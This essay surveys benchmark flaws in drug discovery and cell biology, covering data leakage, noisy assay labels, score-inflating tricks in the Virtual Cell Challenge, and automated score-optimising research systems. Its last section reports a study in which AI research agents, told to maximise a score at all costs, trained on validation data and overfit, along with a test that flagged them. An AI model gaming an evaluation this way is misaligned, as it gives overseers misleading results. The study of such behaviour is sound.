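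Laboratories routinely publish crystal structures and binding strengths for several similar compounds bound to one protein. The overlap arises when some of these complexes end up in the training set and others in the test set. Suppose a training complex has a pK of 7.2, and a test complex with the same protein and the same ligand plus one methyl group has a pK of 7.5. A model that has memorized the training complex can predict 7.2 and be off by only 0.3. It would appear able to work out binding strength from the structure, but it would have no memorized value to use for a protein that nobody has studied.

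In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) compared the CASF complexes with the training complexes by protein shape, ligand structure and ligand position. They found close matches for 49% of the CASF complexes. A program that predicted each complex's binding strength by averaging those of the five most similar training complexes had a correlation of 0.716 with the measured values, about as good as some published neural networks. Matching on the ligand alone gave a correlation of 0.707.

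They then removed about 12% of the training data, including every complex they judged too similar to a test complex, and called the result CleanSplit. The table shows the typical error on CASF-2016, in pK units, before and after this removal. GEMS is their own network.

| Model | Trained on PDBbind | Trained on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 |
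| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 |

Pafnucy went from well ahead of GEMS to well behind it. Unlike on MNIST and ImageNet, the ranking changed along with the scores, probably because some models gain much more from memorizing than others.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward GEMS. Its first scores on CleanSplit were much lower, and its creators then changed the design substantially, so some of its lead may be adaptive overfitting. Their filter also removed a training complex similar to a test complex only if their binding strengths were within one pK unit of each other. The similar complexes that remained therefore had misleading binding strengths, which would hurt a model that copies values from similar complexes and make its drop look larger.

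The best evidence comes from 144 test complexes that had no close match in the original training data. On these, GEMS had an error of 1.483 when trained on all of PDBbind and 1.367 when trained on the smaller CleanSplit. The duplicates had apparently inflated the score and made the model worse. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Leak Proof PDBBind*, similarly retrained four scoring programs on a reorganized version of the data, and the programs generally did better on structures deposited since 2020. *HonestAffinity* (2026) reports that several published models lose 0.10 to 0.20 in correlation on the reorganized data.

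Graber and colleagues wanted to retrain more of the leading models but managed only two, Pafnucy and GenScore. GenScore's performance fell much less than Pafnucy's. Most of the other models lacked public code, training instructions or data.

New benchmarks can leak as well. LIT-PCBA, from 2020, was supposed to fix DUD-E's problems by using compounds that laboratories had tested and found inactive. Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025), in *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*, found 2,491 inactive compounds in both its training and its test data. They also wrote a program that, without any training, scores each molecule by its similarity to a known active. The top 1% of its ranking contained 4.15 times as many actives as expected by chance, taking the median over 15 proteins, which was the same median as two specialized neural networks. But the metric is crude when a protein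 has few actives. One protein has only six in its test set, so a method scores 16.7 if it ranks one of them in the top 1% and zero if it ranks none there.

### Noisy answers

A benchmark's correct answers can also be wrong. Many come from the IC50, the concentration of a compound that halves a protein's activity, which depends on how the laboratory ran the test. If the compound competes with the enzyme's normal raw material, its substrate, then

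$$\text{IC}_{50} = K_i\left(1 + \frac{[S]}{K_m}\right)$$

where $K_i$ measures how tightly the compound binds, $[S]$ is the substrate's concentration, and $K_m$ is the concentration at which the enzyme works at half speed. A laboratory that sets $[S]$ equal to $K_m$ will report an IC50 of $2K_i$. One that uses 19 times as much substrate will report $20K_i$ for the same compound. The results differ tenfold, although neither laboratory has made a mistake.

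Kalliokoski, Kramer and colleagues (2013), in *Comparability of Mixed IC50 Data*, warned that public IC50 values are comparable only under certain conditions. Researchers still combine them because they have few alternatives. Only 54 of the more than 85,000 IC50 assays in ChEMBL, a large public database, cover more than 500 compounds.

Landrum and Riniker (2024), in *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources*, compared results for compounds that different assays had measured against the same protein. About 64% of the pairs of results differed by more than a factor of two, and 27% by more than a factor of ten. Requiring the assays' recorded conditions to match reduced these figures to 48% and 13%, but discarded almost 99% of the data. Values of $K_i$ should not depend on the substrate, but they were about as noisy as IC50 values. One cause was 32 assays on a single enzyme, all from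 papers with the same corresponding author, that sometimes gave inconsistent results.

This noise limits how high an honest score can be. Suppose a measured value is the true value plus an unrelated error, with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, and the measured values have standard deviation $\sigma_y$. Even a model that predicts every true value perfectly will miss the errors, so the share of the variation it can explain is at most

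$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_y^2}$$

The differences between measurements that Landrum and Riniker reported imply an error of roughly half a log unit per measurement. If a test set's values have a standard deviation of 1 log unit, the highest R² a model can be expected to reach is 1 − 0.25/1 = 0.75. For a set of similar compounds with a standard deviation of 0.7, it is 0.49.

A model that scores above the ceiling has probably fitted the errors in the test answers, through leakage or repeated tuning. In *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) put the realistic limit for most biological properties at 0.7 to 0.8 and write that some recent models appear more accurate than the assays that produced their data. A model can be more accurate than a single measurement because it averages over many, but a test with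 noisy answers can't show this.

Noise does less harm in training data. Graber and colleagues found that adding 6,400 noisy IC50 values to their training set slightly improved the predictions.

### Tasks chosen because the data existed

MoleculeNet had more than 1,800 citations by 2023, when the computational chemist Pat Walters wrote on his blog, Practical Cheminformatics, that using it as the standard benchmark was "a mistake", partly because several of its tasks have little to do with the decisions people make in drug projects.

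FreeSolv, one of the datasets, lists the energy that 642 small molecules release or absorb when they move from gas into water. These values are a good check on a simulation program, but a project team would not use them to choose a drug candidate. Another group of datasets contains calculated quantum-mechanical properties. Solubility matters to every drug project, but older solubility collections span ten or more orders of magnitude, while the compounds in a typical project span two or three. By the formula above, a wider range raises the ceiling on a model's score, so a model can score well on these collections and still be unable to rank the compounds a chemist is considering.

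MoleculeNet's creators built it from datasets that were already public, so its tasks largely depended on what data was available. *Blood–brain barrier penetration prediction enhanced by uncertainty estimation* reports that MoleculeNet's dataset on whether molecules enter the brain included mixtures, unreadable structures and duplicates. Cleaning reduced it from 2,053 entries to 1,937.

The available data also shaped the other two datasets. A protein could enter DUD-E only if it had a known structure and many known binders, and a complex could enter PDBbind only if someone had crystallized it. Both therefore favor proteins that researchers already understood fairly well. The review *Scoring Functions for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Using Structure-based Deep Learning* points out that published binding strengths also lean toward strong binders. This is because people tend to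 publish their successes. Drug companies have large, consistent datasets that include the failures, but they rarely release them.

Ranking close relatives of a promising compound is the most important task these benchmarks served badly. Chen and colleagues tried Vina, Gnina and Pafnucy on two very similar molecules that block a blood-clotting protein. One binds about 140 times as tightly as the other, but none of the programs could distinguish them. The problem was still unsolved at CASP in 2024.

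The loss was mostly the years of work on networks whose lead over older programs came from the benchmark data. I would not call it a proven loss of a method, since docking programs and physical simulation stayed in use throughout.

### New splits and blind challenges

The simplest fix is to split the data differently. Researchers can train a model on older compounds and test it on newer ones, or keep all molecules with the same core structure (scaffold) in either the training set or the test set. *Lo-Hi* (Steshin, 2023) goes further, with separate tests for two tasks in a real drug project, finding a new kind of active molecule and improving an existing one.

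A better split doesn't help much if the test answers are public. Therapeutics Data Commons, a popular collection, has leaderboards for 22 properties that affect how the body handles a drug, all split by scaffold. Koleiev and colleagues tried to run the top three models on each leaderboard, ten different models in all. Only three ran properly and reproduced their reported scores. Some of the others had missing or broken code, and some had data leakage. When the group deliberately tuned its own models on the test data, their ranks rose substantially. The count of three may be too low, because the group did not ask the other models' creators for help, and most of its members work for a company with competing models.

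In *Auditing widely used biomolecular benchmarks reveals systematic data inconsistencies*, Schuh, Daniluk and Sieber (2026) checked 51 benchmark datasets and found that most had molecules shared between training and test data. The highest rate relative to dataset size was 4.95%, so exact duplicates are a smaller problem than similar molecules. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between a test molecule and its closest training molecule was 0.78 for datasets that pair drugs with proteins, 0.59 for MoleculeNet and 0.49 for Polaris, the cleanest collection.

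Polaris is a platform for drug-discovery benchmarks that also hosts blind challenges. In early 2025 it ran one with ASAP Discovery, an antiviral research group, and OpenADMET, a project on how the body handles drugs. OpenADMET's *Blind Challenges* cites CASP as a precedent. The organizers used unpublished data from ASAP's search for coronavirus drugs, and 66 teams took part, according to Health Tech World's *Global AI challenge tests Covid drug discovery* (2025). According to Polaris, the three tasks were to predict how strongly compounds block a key viral protein, how they sit in it, and how the body would handle them. For the second task, teams had structures of the Covid virus's protein but also had to predict positions in the MERS virus's version. A follow-up used a company's data instead and drew more than 370 submissions, according to a press release from the winner, Inductive Bio (2026).

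These challenges remove most of the opportunity for leakage, and their tasks come from real projects. But each set of answers can serve as a blind test only once. The organizers published the 2025 data afterward, as Polaris' *Unblinded Dataset for the ADMET challenge* shows, so researchers can now tune on it like any other public test. A new round needs new compounds that someone has paid to make and measure.

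Researchers have adopted the repairs unevenly. *Physical priors improve performance of structure-based binding affinity models* (September 2026) uses a leak-proof split of PDBbind, while *ProQSAR* (April 2026) still reports results on MoleculeNet.

### Atomistic simulation

Similar problems have appeared in the neighboring field of simulating molecules and materials atom by atom. Researchers there train models to reproduce the energies and forces from quantum-mechanical calculations, which are too slow for large systems. In *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem*, Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues (2026) write that new models appear almost weekly and that "benchmarks struggle to keep up".

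The score here also measures accuracy about real materials only indirectly, because the reference calculations are approximations. According to Behler and colleagues, in demanding simulations a general-purpose model often differs less from its reference calculation than that calculation differs from experiment. Matching the reference more closely would then do little to improve predictions about real materials. Small differences in the settings of these calculations can also make two groups' datasets incompatible, much as differences in assay conditions do for IC50 values. But researchers in this field have an advantage over drug chemists, because they can generate more reference data almost routinely with a computer.

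## The Virtual Cell Challenge

The benchmarks for drug molecules reused data from experiments run for other purposes. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit, instead ran new experiments to create a benchmark, and hoped that a field would organize around it. In June 2025 it announced the Virtual Cell Challenge, a yearly contest to predict how switching off one gene changes the activity of the others in a cell. The long-term goal is a "virtual cell", a computer model that predicts how a cell will respond to an intervention. According to Arc Institute (2025), researchers had struggled to compare such models because everyone used different data and tests. Arc co-founder Patrick Hsu named CASP as the example to follow.

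### The task and the data

An active gene produces RNA, so the amount of RNA from each gene shows roughly how active that gene is. Arc's experiments used CRISPR interference, which represses a chosen gene without cutting the DNA, and then counted the RNA molecules in each cell. Counting destroys the cell, as Hugging Face's *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge* (2025) explains, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after repressing a gene. They have to compare treated cells with untreated control cells, which also differ from one another.

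Arc silenced 300 genes, one at a time, in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 1,000 cells for each. Entrants received the results for 150 genes as training data. Arc used the results for another 50 to score a live leaderboard and withheld the last 100 for the final ranking. Teams could also train on any other data they had. First prize was worth $100,000 in cash and computing credits. Nvidia sponsored the challenge, as did 10x Genomics and Ultima Genomics, whose products Arc used to make the measurements.

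### Three metrics

The perturbation discrimination score (PDS) measures whether a model can tell the effects of different genes apart. The scoring program takes the predicted RNA profile for a silenced gene $t$ and adds up its differences from a measured profile over about 18,000 genes. It does this for every silenced gene in the test and counts how many wrong profiles are closer to the prediction than the right one:

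$$r_t = \#\{\,p \neq t : D_{tp} < D_{tt}\,\} \qquad \text{PDS} = 1 - \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t} r_t$$

Here $D_{tp}$ is the total difference between the prediction for gene $t$ and the measured profile for gene $p$, # means "the number of", and $T$ is the number of silenced genes. Guessing scores about 0.5, and a prediction scores 0.9 if 5 of 50 measured profiles are closer to it than the right one is.

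The differential expression score (DES) is the share of genes that really changed that the model also identified:

$$\text{DES} = \frac{|G_{\text{pred}} \cap G_{\text{true}}|}{|G_{\text{true}}|}$$

A statistical test comparing treated and control cells determines which genes changed. If a model predicts more changed genes than there actually were, the program keeps only that actual number, choosing the genes with the largest predicted changes. Arc chose this metric because biologists often care most about the list of changed genes.

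The third metric, the mean absolute error (MAE), averages the difference between predicted and measured activity over all genes. Arc meant it to catch whatever the other two missed.

To combine the metrics, Arc compared each with a simple baseline. An entrant who writes as lcmchris, in *virtual cell challenge*, gives the baseline values as 0.106 for DES, 0.514 for PDS and 0.027 for MAE. The overall score was

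$$\frac{100}{3}\left[\frac{\text{DES} - 0.106}{1 - 0.106} + \frac{\text{PDS} - 0.514}{1 - 0.514} + \frac{0.027 - \text{MAE}}{0.027}\right]$$

with any negative term counted as zero. By this formula, an extra 0.01 of PDS was worth 0.69 points and an extra 0.01 of DES only 0.37. The zero floor turned out to matter more. Almost no model could beat the baseline on MAE, because most genes barely respond and the measurements are noisy, and a model that was slightly worse than the baseline lost no more than one that was twenty times worse.

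### Better scores without better biology

By October entrants had found that they could raise their scores by transforming their predictions, for example by multiplying the predicted changes by a large number. Suppose that silencing gene A changes two other genes by +4 and −4, and silencing gene B changes them by +1 and 0. A model predicts +1 and −1 for A. The total difference is 6 from A's true profile and only 1 from B's, so the prediction is closer to B. Multiplied by ten, it becomes +10 and −10, which is 12 away from A and 19 from B. The model now gets full credit for telling A from B, although its error has doubled.

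The reason is that once the predictions are larger than any real change,

$$d(c\hat{y}, y) = c\sum_g |\hat{y}_g| - \sum_g \text{sign}(\hat{y}_g)\, y_g$$

where $\hat{y}$ holds the predicted changes and $y$ the measured ones, $d$ is the total difference between them, $c$ is the multiplier and $g$ runs over the genes. The first sum is the same for every profile, so the ranking depends only on the predicted direction of each gene's change. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, analyzed this effect, and they used it in the entry that came third. A model still needs to know the directions, so multiplying only exploits knowledge that it already has.

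The trick for DES required no knowledge of the silenced gene. Some entrants submitted control cells as raw counts and treated cells as logarithms. A count of 100 becomes 4.6 and a count of 1 becomes 0.7, so every gene appears to have changed, and the most active genes appear to have changed most. In the real data, the statistical test also flags the most active genes most often, whichever gene the experimenters silenced. The blogger gmdbioinformatics (2025) reported in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* that random data transformed this way sometimes outscored the top models.

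Arc changed its software to reject such mismatched submissions. In *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, the student entrant claudiachu99 describes getting around the fix by filling the control cells with values near zero and submitting the same average cell as the prediction for every silenced gene. The table compares this with other attempts by the same team.

| Submission | DES | PDS | MAE | Score |
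|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc's baseline | 0.106 | 0.514 | 0.027 | 0 |
| Copy the training gene with the most similar cell and RNA counts | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.036 | 5.8 |
| Mark the most active genes as changed | 0.239 | 0.519 | 0.157 | 5.3 |
| Same average cell for every gene, controls near zero | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.026 | 10.19 |

The last score comes from the training data, because the team had the idea too late to try it on the leaderboard. The copying method worked because Arc had told entrants how many cells it measured for each test gene and how much RNA those cells contained. Silencing an important gene harms the cells, so those numbers roughly indicate how many genes changed. In earlier tests, the team had matched genes by the spelling of their names, which scored higher than matching them by biological function.

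### What won in 2025

More than 5,000 people registered, over 1,200 teams submitted results and over 300 made a final submission. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes the winning entries. The first-place team, from the company BioMap Research, combined a large pretrained network with simple statistics, including how often each gene had changed in the training data and its average activity. The DES trick relies on the same regularities, but the team used them as legitimate inputs to a model. Xi Peng of Sichuan University came second with a plain neural network, after noticing that PDS carried about twice the weight of DES.

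Teams could do well without scale or private data. The third-placed team used a statistical method that drew on results from other cell lines. *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge* describes a model that trained in minutes. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) reports that a type of regression from 1970 led the contest for a while and finished 15th.

Arc noticed during the contest that MAE had stopped affecting the rankings. It thought changing the rules midway would be unfair, so it added a second $100,000 prize for the best average rank on seven metrics. Only the 50 entries that scored highest under the original, flawed formula were eligible for this prize. Altos Labs won it with a generative model pretrained on about 7 million cells. Arc concluded that no single metric captures a model's quality, and that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines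 on all metrics.

### Large models against addition

A controlled comparison published during the contest had reached a similar conclusion. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models (large networks pretrained on many cells) and two other deep-learning models. Their main test used an experiment that increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random splits.

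One baseline predicted no change at all. Another just added the effects of the two single genes:

$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_0 + (y_A - y_0) + (y_B - y_0)$$

Here $y_0$ is a gene's activity in control cells, on a logarithmic scale, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ are its activity when the experimenters turn up gene A or gene B. If turning up A raises the gene's activity by 1.0 and turning up B lowers it by 0.4, the baseline predicts a rise of 0.6 when both are turned up. All seven models had larger errors than this baseline. The main reason to want a complex model is to find interactions, where a pair's joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. The additive baseline can't find any, but the models were no better at finding them than the baseline that predicted no change.

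For single genes that were missing from the training data, the group used a linear model,

$$\hat{Y} = G W P^{\top} + b$$

in which $G$ and $P$ describe each measured gene and each altered gene by a short list of numbers, $W$ holds the learned weights, and $b$ is each measured gene's average in the training data. None of the deep models consistently beat this linear model, or even the average alone. The linear model improved when $P$ came from an experiment that had altered the same genes in another cell line, but much less when it came from models pretrained on ordinary cells.

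Others found much the same. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at Pfizer, reported in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning methods. *Systema* (2025) found on ten datasets that averages performed about as well as three established models. Altering very different genes can set off a common response, for example because the cells are under stress. The average captures this response, so a model can score well on a metric that doesn't subtract it without predicting the effects specific to each gene.

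*Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (Saram Consulting, 2026) says the main reply in defense of deep learning is that the metrics are miscalibrated. The objection is reasonable. If most genes don't respond, the average has a small error, and even a perfect model has little room to beat it. One could check this by scoring a repeat of the experiment as if it were a prediction. If the repeat barely beats the average, the metric can't be used to identify a good model. But miscalibration would explain a tie with a simple baseline better than a loss to one, and the seven models did worse than a simple sum. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, says that foundation models do better on some metrics in several newer benchmarks and that the question is still open.

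### The 2026 round

Arc made the second contest harder and replaced the original three metrics with a broader set of six. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), Arc silenced genes in six new cell lines, three for the leaderboard and three for the final test, and released no training set. Entrants saw only untreated cells from each line and a list of genes. Arc set the task this way because biologists can't easily run these experiments on rare cell types or on diseased cells that don't survive in a dish.

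Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won with a score of 0.4399, according to DeepTech (2026), a Chinese technology outlet. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348, and the next five teams were within 0.02 of that score. The leading teams whose methods are known looked up what happened when each test gene was silenced in other cells, then adjusted the result to the new cell line. Of the 300 test genes, 277 were already in public data for one widely used cell line. FlowState combined 222 public datasets from 128 studies. Xaira Therapeutics, in third place, had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but the team corrected the model's output with existing experiments.

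Illumina's lead is probably due in large part to its Billion Cell Atlas, which covers more than 200 cell lines. Illumina (2026) credited the atlas in the headline of its announcement. Because teams trained on different data, the ranking can't show whose method was best. Marie and colleagues found the same problem in many machine translation papers.

Arc's analysis of the results was more informative than the ranking. In the experiments, the responses of different cell lines to the same silenced gene had a similarity of 0.55, but the top ten models on the leaderboard predicted responses with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89. The models had therefore learned what cells have in common but missed much of what makes each cell line different. They also predicted too many changes. Silencing a gene typically changed 22 to 44 others, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. David Burke, an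 adviser to Arc, said the models did not yet add much information beyond a real measurement in another cell line.

### What a high score would show

Arc described the contest as a "Turing test" for virtual cells, which a model passes if it can stand in for the real experiment. A model could pass without representing much of how a cell works. The contest scores predictions against RNA counts from laboratory cell lines in which one gene has been silenced. These counts don't directly measure proteins, which carry out most of a cell's functions, or show how a cell behaves inside a tissue. Most drugs block a protein rather than reduce its RNA, and the two can have different effects. Turbine, which did well in the contest, says that predicting RNA is not the end goal.

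CASP predictions were easier to score because the score measures the positions of atoms, and a biologist can use a structure directly. A distance between two lists of 18,000 RNA counts is harder to interpret. claudiachu99 suggests scoring a smaller set of features that matter to biologists, such as the activity of groups of genes that work together, or a cell's shape and function. This would probably help, but someone would have to choose the groups, and that choice would favor some models over others.

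A model that understands cells should predict well where simple rules fail, such as for pairs of genes that interact or cells that respond unusually. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that models failed on interacting genes, and Arc found that they did poorly on cells with unusual responses. A model that only transfers known responses between cell lines could still spare researchers many experiments, just as AlphaFold is useful to people who don't care how proteins fold.

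### An early failure in public

The case for Arc's approach is that the contest's flaws came to light quickly. Entrants found the main ones within about four months and discussed them openly, and a new scoring system followed the next summer. In machine translation, the best-known criticism of BLEU took four years to appear, and most papers still relied on BLEU alone in 2020. Without a shared test, each group would have gone on reporting success by its own measure. Hani Goodarzi, one of the contest's leaders, told Maggie Chen in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* that in ordinary publications "everyone is the hero of their own story". John Moult told Chen that without CASP, his field would have spent years on ideas that turned out not to work. In *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, the critic nathanlapierre731428 praised the effort despite thinking the metrics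 had substantial problems.

The field lost months of work by hundreds of teams, some of it spent on multipliers and control cells. Much of this loss was avoidable. Before the launch, Arc could have scored some deliberately foolish submissions, such as the average cell, a prediction multiplied by ten and data in the wrong units. This would have taken a few weeks and exposed most of the tricks, so Arc could still have run a better contest in 2025. Such checks are becoming more important as entrants hand the search for a better score to AI systems. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes one such project.

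It is too early to say whether the contest has led the field to neglect a good question or method. The most likely to be neglected are predicting the effects of silencing genes that nobody has silenced in any cell, and predicting the effects of silencing several genes at once. The 2025 contest tested new genes, but in 2026 teams could look up nearly all the tested genes in data from other cell lines, so researchers pursuing the prize have less reason to work on either problem.

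## AI systems that do research by raising a score

Entrants in the Virtual Cell Challenge mostly raised their scores by hand, one idea at a time. Several research groups have automated this process. A language model reads a program and its score, then writes a changed version. A computer runs and scores the new version, then adds it to a collection. The language model then changes one of the better programs in the collection. After a few hundred rounds, the system returns the program with the highest score.

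Benchmark researchers have always worked roughly this way, but a person editing a program usually knows what the score is for and may stop when a result looks silly. The score guides the automated loop, so anything the score leaves out affects the search only if someone writes it into the instructions.

### Scorable tasks

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva et al., 2025) describes Google's version of the loop, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). ERA works on "scorable tasks", in which a computer can grade a program's output with a number. Forecasting hospital admissions qualifies because anyone can later compare the forecast with the count, but explaining why admissions fell does not.

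ERA arranges its programs in a tree, with each program attached to the one that the language model changed to make it. To choose the next program $u$ to change, it looks for the highest value of

$$R(u) + \frac{1}{|T|}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + V(u)}$$

where $R(u)$ is the program's rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and $|T|$ is the number of programs in the tree. $V(u)$ counts the program and all its descendants, and $N$ is the sum of these counts over the tree. The second term is a bonus for programs that the system has not explored much.

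For example, suppose a tree has 100 programs and $N = 400$. The best program has a rank of 1, but it has 23 descendants, so its bonus is only 0.008 and its total is 1.008. The sixth-best program has a rank of 0.949 and no descendants, so its bonus is 0.1 and its total is 1.049. ERA therefore goes back to a program like the sixth-best instead of continuing with the best one.

ERA can keep working on a program that is slightly worse than the best, which partly answers Bourlard's complaint that speech researchers dropped any change that raised the error rate. But in the example, only the top ten programs can be chosen next, so a very different method that starts in fiftieth place would get no further attempts at that point. ERA's users get around this by starting a separate search for each research idea, with a summary of the idea in the instructions.

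### Cells and epidemics

Laboratories that measure gene activity in single cells get different results partly because their equipment and procedures differ. Batch integration means removing the differences this causes while keeping the real differences between cells. The public benchmark OpenProblems ranks methods for this on 13 metrics and six datasets with more than 1.7 million cells in total.

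Aygün and colleagues kept those six datasets out of the search. ERA improved its programs on 20,000 cells from another dataset, and the researchers used a further 20,000 to choose among repeated searches. On the OpenProblems data, ERA's versions of eight out of nine published methods beat the originals. The best version started from a method that links each cell to similar cells in every batch. On its 429th attempt, ERA added a correction from an older method, ComBat, and the finished program scored 14% higher than the best published method. ERA also combined methods in pairs, and 24 of the 55 combinations beat both of the methods they were made from. Altogether, 40 of 87 programs beat everything on the leaderboard.

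The search never used the test datasets, so overfitting to the data can't explain these results. But it did have the code for the evaluation metrics, so the experiment shows that ERA can raise these metrics on new cells, not that biologists would learn more from the result. The metrics rely on existing labels for cell types, so a method that revealed an unknown type would probably not score higher for it. The best published method on the leaderboard was ComBat itself, which dates from 2007. Either the newer methods are no better, or they are better at something the 13 metrics don't measure.

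The epidemic task has a clearer score. During the COVID season, research teams send the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention weekly forecasts of hospital admissions in 52 states and territories. The agency combines them into an ensemble, which has usually been the hardest forecast to beat. The agency's metric penalizes forecasts that are far from the actual count or that give a misleading range. For 2024–25, ERA averaged 26 and the ensemble 29, where lower is better.

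ERA had an advantage, though, because it made its forecasts afterward with the data available on May 1, 2025, while the human teams had only the figures that existed in the week of each forecast. Aygün and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored any difference between the two sets of data. They also report that 14 of ERA's strategies beat the ensemble, but they compared more than 30 strategies over only three weeks of forecasts, so some may have won by luck.

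### AlphaEvolve and the systems of 2026

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs and uses a language model to modify the better ones. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 mathematics problems. In most of them, the goal is to find an object that is extreme in some way, such as the densest packing of some shapes. AlphaEvolve usually evolved programs that search for such an object, and gave each program a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. The system matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several.

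The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve gave it more than a scoring rule. On one problem about sets of points, it stalled well short of the known record. When they told it only that a set of the record size existed, it soon found much better sets and eventually matched the record. They found that expert advice almost always helped, and that the system was best at finding constructions already within reach of current mathematics.

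Such searches have become cheap. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports breaking ten circle-packing records with a single script for $28. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses a similar approach to fill a grid with as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns. A more ambitious system, The AI Scientist, proposes research directions in machine learning, runs the experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), each stage of experiments starts from the best-performing version of the previous stage, so a score still guides the experiments.

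It is less clear how much the elaborate search methods contribute. Gideoni, Risi and Gal found in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) that simple alternatives did about as well in several domains. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that independent attempts can often match an evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. Aygün and colleagues' results are more favorable to search. ERA beat the best of many independent attempts in nine of ten comparisons, and the difference in the tenth was within the normal variation between runs.

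Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, show that researchers often can't tell which search method is better. They ran three methods 40 times each on five tasks. On a task about moving data cheaply between cloud providers, EvoX ranked last by the expected result of one run but first by the best result of 40. Most papers report one to three runs, so more runs could easily have changed their rankings.

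### How far repeated testing can mislead

An automated system may test thousands of programs on the same data, which raises the risk of adaptive overfitting. How large the risk is depends on whether earlier scores guide the choice of later models.

Suppose someone fixes $k$ models in advance and scores them all on the same $n$ test cases. The chance that any one score is off by a large amount shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows, and with $k$ models there are $k$ chances of a bad error. The largest error is therefore of order

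$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}}$$

With 10,000 test cases and 1,000 models, this is about 2.6 percentage points, leaving out constants. If each model may depend on the earlier scores, the error can reach order

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

which is about 32 points. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes the guarantee in this case as exponentially worse in $k$, since $k$ has taken the place of its logarithm.

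A deliberately bad procedure shows how this happens. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers came from coin flips, so no model can really do better than 50%. A researcher makes 1,000 models that guess at random. Most score within half a point of 50%, and the luckiest gets about 51.6%. The researcher then reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50% and has all 1,000 vote on each question. The combined model gets about 60% on this test, because each score revealed a little about the answers and the vote combined that information. On any new test, it gets about 50%.

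*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reported that scores on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-analysis contests, frequently showed significant overfitting. Contestants can repeatedly check their models against a public leaderboard, but a separate test set decides the final ranking. According to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), in 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two rankings in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The ImageNet rankings held up when the photographs were changed, which also suggests little substantial overfitting.

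Real researchers apparently don't behave like the one in the example. Mania, Miller and colleagues argue in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that contestants' models make mostly the same predictions, so each new score provides little new information. Another explanation is that researchers often look only at whether they beat their previous best. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt argue in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) that tests with many possible answers per question are harder to overfit.

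### Do research agents overfit more than people?

Bertran and colleagues, who work at Amazon, tested this directly. They had an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, including ImageNet, over up to several hundred rounds. The agent could train on one set of data and ask for scores on a validation set whose examples it couldn't see. On all eight tasks, the validation scores stayed close to the scores on a third set that the agent never used.

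They then tested whether a fresh agent could reproduce each improvement from a short description of the method, without access to the validation data. With descriptions of at most 32 tokens, the agent beat the original result or came within 5% of it in 38 of 41 cases. A description that short can't contain much information about the peculiarities of 5,000 validation examples.

The experiment is reassuring, but the agents may have avoided overfitting partly by staying close to familiar ideas. Such short descriptions work because both agents can already use the standard methods of machine learning and need only be told which ones to combine. A truly new method would presumably take longer to explain.

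Agents overfit readily when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs. Some agents trained on those examples. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on the third set. The reproduction test flagged all 38 and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

Other automated searches show smaller problems. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), studied programs that tune a model's settings and found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of runs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, and the gains on test data were smaller than those measured during the search. So the finding about human contests seems to hold, roughly, for agents that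 see only scores from a sound test. None of these experiments ran nearly as many trials as a company could afford.

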